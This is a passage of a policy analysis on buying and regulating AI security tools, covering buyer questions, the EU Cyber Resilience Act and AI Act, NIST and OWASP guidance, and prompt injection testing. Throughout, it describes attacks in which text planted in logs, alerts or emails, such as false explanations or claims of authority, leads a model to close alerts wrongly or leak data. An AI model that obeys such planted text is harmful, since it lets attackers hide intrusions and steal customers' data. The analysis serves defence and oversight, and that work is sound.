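When a customer switches off an AI feature, the chat window might disappear while automatic summaries keep sending text to the model. If the model replaced an older classifier, switching it off may also leave the customer with less protection than before the upgrade. The simplest way to find out what switching the feature off does is to ask the vendor to run the same attacks with it on and off, which also provides the figures for the on/off test. Software updates can add AI features that the customer didn't choose, so a contract should require notice before a new one starts.

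For a tool that closes alerts, the buyer should ask how many attacks it missed entirely in testing, because Canale's simulation showed that the number of wrongly closed alerts can make a tool look better or worse than it is. The buyer should also ask whether the software treats a refusal or a garbled answer from the model as a pass.

A figure for resistance to attack means little unless the buyer knows how many attempts each attacker had, what the attacker learned between attempts, which version of the model they attacked and who paid for the test. For a SOC tool, the test should include false explanations as well as planted instructions, because false explanations worked best in both Pandey and Bhujang's experiment and Canale's.

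A buyer can ask a vendor when it received, answered and fixed past security reports. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for almost six weeks, Google fixed its bug-report bot within four days, and Microsoft took between one and eight months to fix its Copilot flaws. A buyer can write to the vendor's security address to see whether anybody replies. The buyer should also ask whether the vendor tells customers about flaws it repairs on its own servers, since customers may otherwise never learn that their data was at risk.

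Small companies have little power to make a large vendor answer questions, but they can check permissions, defaults and closing rules themselves during a trial. Public bodies and large companies can write the remaining questions into a tender, along with the right to run their own tests.

### Why average accuracy does not answer these questions

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and in most security queues the great majority of items are harmless. In Microsoft's phishing trial, 12% of the emails were malicious, so a tool that called every email harmless would have been 88% accurate. In the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, a tool that closed every alert would be 99.99% accurate and catch no attacks. Recall, the share of attacks a tool catches, avoids this problem, but vendors usually measure it on attacks that weren't designed to mislead the model.

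An average also mixes easy and hard conditions, and attackers do not spread their efforts evenly across them. For example, the overall success rate of 16.1% in the Emerging Evaluations Project's log experiment is a poor guide for a small organisation with few logs, which could face a rate nearer 60%.

An assistant could answer every question correctly and still send a customer's files to a stranger. Only its permissions and the ways it can send data out determine whether this is possible.

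### The Cyber Resilience Act

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the European Union, including products from makers based elsewhere. Makers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

From that later date, a product must have a secure default configuration, limit its attack surface, protect the data it handles and record relevant internal activity. The maker must test its security regularly, repair flaws without delay, give outsiders an address for reporting flaws and publish information about the ones it has fixed. A maker that breaks these rules, or the reporting rules, can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

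These requirements cover several of the buyer's questions, but their wording is general and does not mention language models. The ban on selling a product with a known exploitable vulnerability is hard to apply to a model, because every maker of an assistant that reads strangers' text knows that a planted instruction will sometimes work. Read literally, the rule could keep such assistants off the market. The Act probably allows a softer reading, because its requirements depend on a risk assessment, and it calls a flaw exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A maker that has blocked every outgoing route could argue that planted text cannot leak data in practice, but a maker would find it harder to argue that the flaw is not exploitable if its product can run commands on a stranger's suggestion.

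The Act requires a stricter assessment before sale for listed types of "important" product, including software that removes malware and SIEM systems, which collect and search a company's security logs. Firewalls and intrusion detection systems are in a higher class, for which an outside body must take part in the assessment. The listing depends on a product's core function, so a log system stays on the list when its maker adds a model to it. A general office assistant is not on the list, although several of the worst leaks came from one.

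The Act also covers products that become riskier after their sale. According to the European Union, "the addition of new features typically leads to a broader attack surface", and a feature update can count as a *substantial modification*. Products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 need to meet the new requirements only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards. A vendor that adds a language model to such a product in 2028 may therefore have to bring the whole product up to the new standard. The rule may also encourage vendors to add such features before the deadline.

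The Act only partly covers online services. It applies to a maker's remote processing if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions, while an EU directive on network security covers cloud services in general. Copilot in an installed copy of Word would probably fall under the Act because it depends on Microsoft's servers. GitHub's Agentic Workflows look more like a cloud service. The Act's main rules apply to free open-source software only if its maker earns money from it, so whether they apply to Cline would depend on its maker's business.

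### What makers must report

Companies used to disclose flaws mainly by choice. The law firm Skadden tells its clients in *Get Ready* (2026) that the new legal duty may also increase pressure on them to repair flaws and inform customers.

The duty, which the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page summarises, covers flaws that attackers have used and severe incidents that affect a product's security. In both cases, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. The maker sends these reports through a single online platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users about the problem and how they can protect themselves.

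Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act has begun, according to the NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page. The reporting duty covers products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). The Commission's guidance on the Act, published in July, is not binding. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, makers do not have to search their old products for past exploitation, but a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, even for a product the maker no longer supports.

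Few of the flaws found in AI assistants would have triggered this duty. The Act exempts flaws found through good-faith research, and researchers found EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak, GitLost and GrafanaGhost. Nobody knows of an attacker who used them. The clearest candidate for a report is the unauthorised release of Cline, which came almost seven months before the duty began. The Act's example of a severe incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into a maker's update channel. The Cline release delivered OpenClaw, which was not malicious, but the same access could have delivered malicious code.

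### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or output. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which fairly describes text planted in a log. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

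Most security tools probably fall outside this class. The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, but the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A tool that looks for disloyal insiders might be an exception, because the list also includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers. The postponement therefore changes little for a typical triage agent, and the Cyber Resilience Act matters more.

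When both laws apply to a high-risk product, and its maker meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and documents this, the product also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. The maker must separately show that the system is accurate and robust. A wrong verdict caused by a false explanation could count as either a security failure or a lack of robustness.

### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

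The US standards agency NIST has drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, open for comment until 30 January 2026, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It sorts its suggested measures into three priority levels, which helps a buyer with limited time. The draft is guidance, so a vendor has to follow it only if a customer writes it into a contract.

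When governments buy products covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, they must take the Act's security requirements into account, including how well the maker handles flaws. Any buyer, public or private, may demand more than the Act requires.

OWASP's documents are also voluntary, but they address the buyer's questions more directly. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, its Agent Control Standard aims to let an organisation control an agent and see what it can access, what it did and why. Records of this kind would show which tools an agent used on a stranger's text. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also announced new sponsors and said that OWASP had linked its 2026 list of the top ten risks to NIST's frameworks. Several of the sponsors sell AI security products, so a buyer should not treat the list as a neutral measure of how much to spend.

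According to the Emerging Evaluations Project, OWASP's advice on prevention includes having one model read untrusted text while a separate, more privileged model controls the tools. A buyer can ask whether a product works this way. The design makes it harder for planted text to trigger an action directly, but it offers less protection against a wrong verdict, because the first model may still misjudge the text.

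### Flaws and incidents without a CVE

Many organisations check a product's record in the CVE catalogue, and some use software that does this automatically. This works poorly for AI tools. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) listed eight major AI incidents between 1 January and 11 April, of which one received a CVE. The project describes the list as a selection, so one in eight is not a reliable rate. Its review of the third quarter gives CVE numbers only "where available".

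Some AI incidents reasonably have no CVE number, because a CVE entry describes a flaw in a product and these incidents involve no such flaw. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one case from the early 2026 review, in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to speed up a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of sensitive data. Other failures come from a customer's settings. The fault in Cline's bug-report job was in a file Cline had written for its own use, and another project could use the same Anthropic software safely.

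Flaws in hosted services may also go without a CVE entry because an entry mainly tells customers which version to replace, and they have nothing to replace when a vendor repairs its own servers. Many vendors assign the CVE numbers for their own products, so they decide whether an entry would be useful. Microsoft issued one for EchoLeak although customers had nothing to install, so a hosted service can have an entry if its owner wants one. A model's general tendency to follow planted text does not fit the catalogue's format, because it has no affected version and no complete fix.

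Counting catalogue entries can mislead a buyer, because a company that publishes more of its flaws looks less safe. Microsoft's Copilot has several entries, while the CodeRabbit breach has none. A buyer would do better to ask each vendor for a list of every flaw it has fixed in the past two years, including those without a catalogue number, and to search for researchers' reports by product name.

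The Cyber Resilience Act should narrow this gap from December 2027, when makers must start publishing a description of each fixed flaw, its severity and its effects. This duty also covers flaws found by researchers, although a maker can delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. The reports that makers have been sending since September are confidential, and ENISA's first report on trends in them is not due until September 2028.

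### Mandatory tests for prompt injection

The Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that regulators and public buyers ask for evidence of prompt injection tests in realistic workflows. For a SOC tool, this would mean planting text in logs and alerts and checking the tool's summaries. The project also wants vendors and users to document where a person must review the output and where it triggers an action automatically. It distinguishes real human review from review that exists only on paper, where analysts under pressure approve whatever the tool has written.

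Such tests cost money, mostly for skilled people who can invent new attacks and little of it for computing, and small vendors would be hit hardest. A sensible rule could follow the Cyber Resilience Act and set stricter requirements for firewalls and log systems than for a tool that labels bug reports.

A bigger problem is that tests become outdated. A vendor can train a model to resist the exact wording of an official test while attackers switch to other methods. For example, the undefended model in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment would have passed a mandatory test built only on direct orders, but false claims of authority fooled it two times in three.

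A regulator could instead fix the conditions of the test and leave the wording open. An independent tester would write new attacks each time, could retry them, and would test the product as sold, with its real permissions. The vendor would repeat the test after changing the model. The test needs a large sample because 50 independent failed attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, and it takes about 300 to bring that down to 1%. Even a good test can't certify that a product is safe, and the six agencies that issued the April 2026 guidance doubted that current methods could reliably validate an agent at all. But a test can reveal that a product is bad, which helps a buyer comparing four products.

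### Off by default

A rule could also require vendors to ship AI features turned off by default. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings from December 2027, but it doesn't specify whether that means a model should be off. Defaults matter because most customers never change them, and the European Parliament had to investigate features that nobody there had chosen.

A default does not protect people who change it, as Cline did when it let strangers start its bot. A blanket rule would also delay useful protection. A small company with a large backlog of alerts might never find the setting, and by the previous section's figures, it would miss more attacks without the model than with it.

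A narrower rule would be less burdensome. The vendor could leave on a model that can only mark an email as more suspicious, and ship with riskier powers turned off, such as closing alerts, running commands or sending data out after reading a stranger's text. Customers would have to turn on each of those powers separately.

The Act already contains a related protection that could be more useful than either rule. Where technically feasible, makers must deliver security updates separately from new functions, so a customer could install a security fix without also accepting a new assistant.

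### Wider incident reporting

The main objection to strict reporting deadlines is that they take people away from the repair, and a small team may have nobody to spare in the first 24 hours of an incident. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to an attacker. The Act partly addresses these concerns by allowing a short early warning, letting the national team delay passing on sensitive details, and exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Cline's case suggests that silence can delay a repair more than paperwork does, since the company acted on Khan's report only after he had published it.

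Extending the duty to serious flaws that researchers find, as some propose, seems unnecessary for now. It would give authorities a much fuller picture, because researchers found almost all the known flaws in these assistants. But it might also discourage companies from inviting researchers in, and it would flood authorities with reports of flaws that nobody has exploited. The Act's later duty to publish fixed flaws provides much of the same benefit without a 24-hour deadline.

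The more serious weakness is that attacks that suppress alerts may go unreported. A maker must report an exploited flaw only once it knows of the flaw and has reliable evidence that someone exploited it, but when a planted sentence gets an alert closed, nobody may notice for months. If the customer eventually finds the intrusion, its investigators may blame an ordinary mistake by the model. Security products have always missed some attacks, and makers do not report each miss as a flaw. The Act does not clearly distinguish a miss from a manipulated verdict, although its definition of a vulnerability includes any "susceptibility" of a product, which is broad enough to cover manipulation.

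Customers would have to supply the missing evidence. An organisation that keeps the text its model read and each verdict can check after an intrusion whether the attacker wrote any of that text to target the model. Reporting such a finding to the vendor would then start the 24-hour clock.
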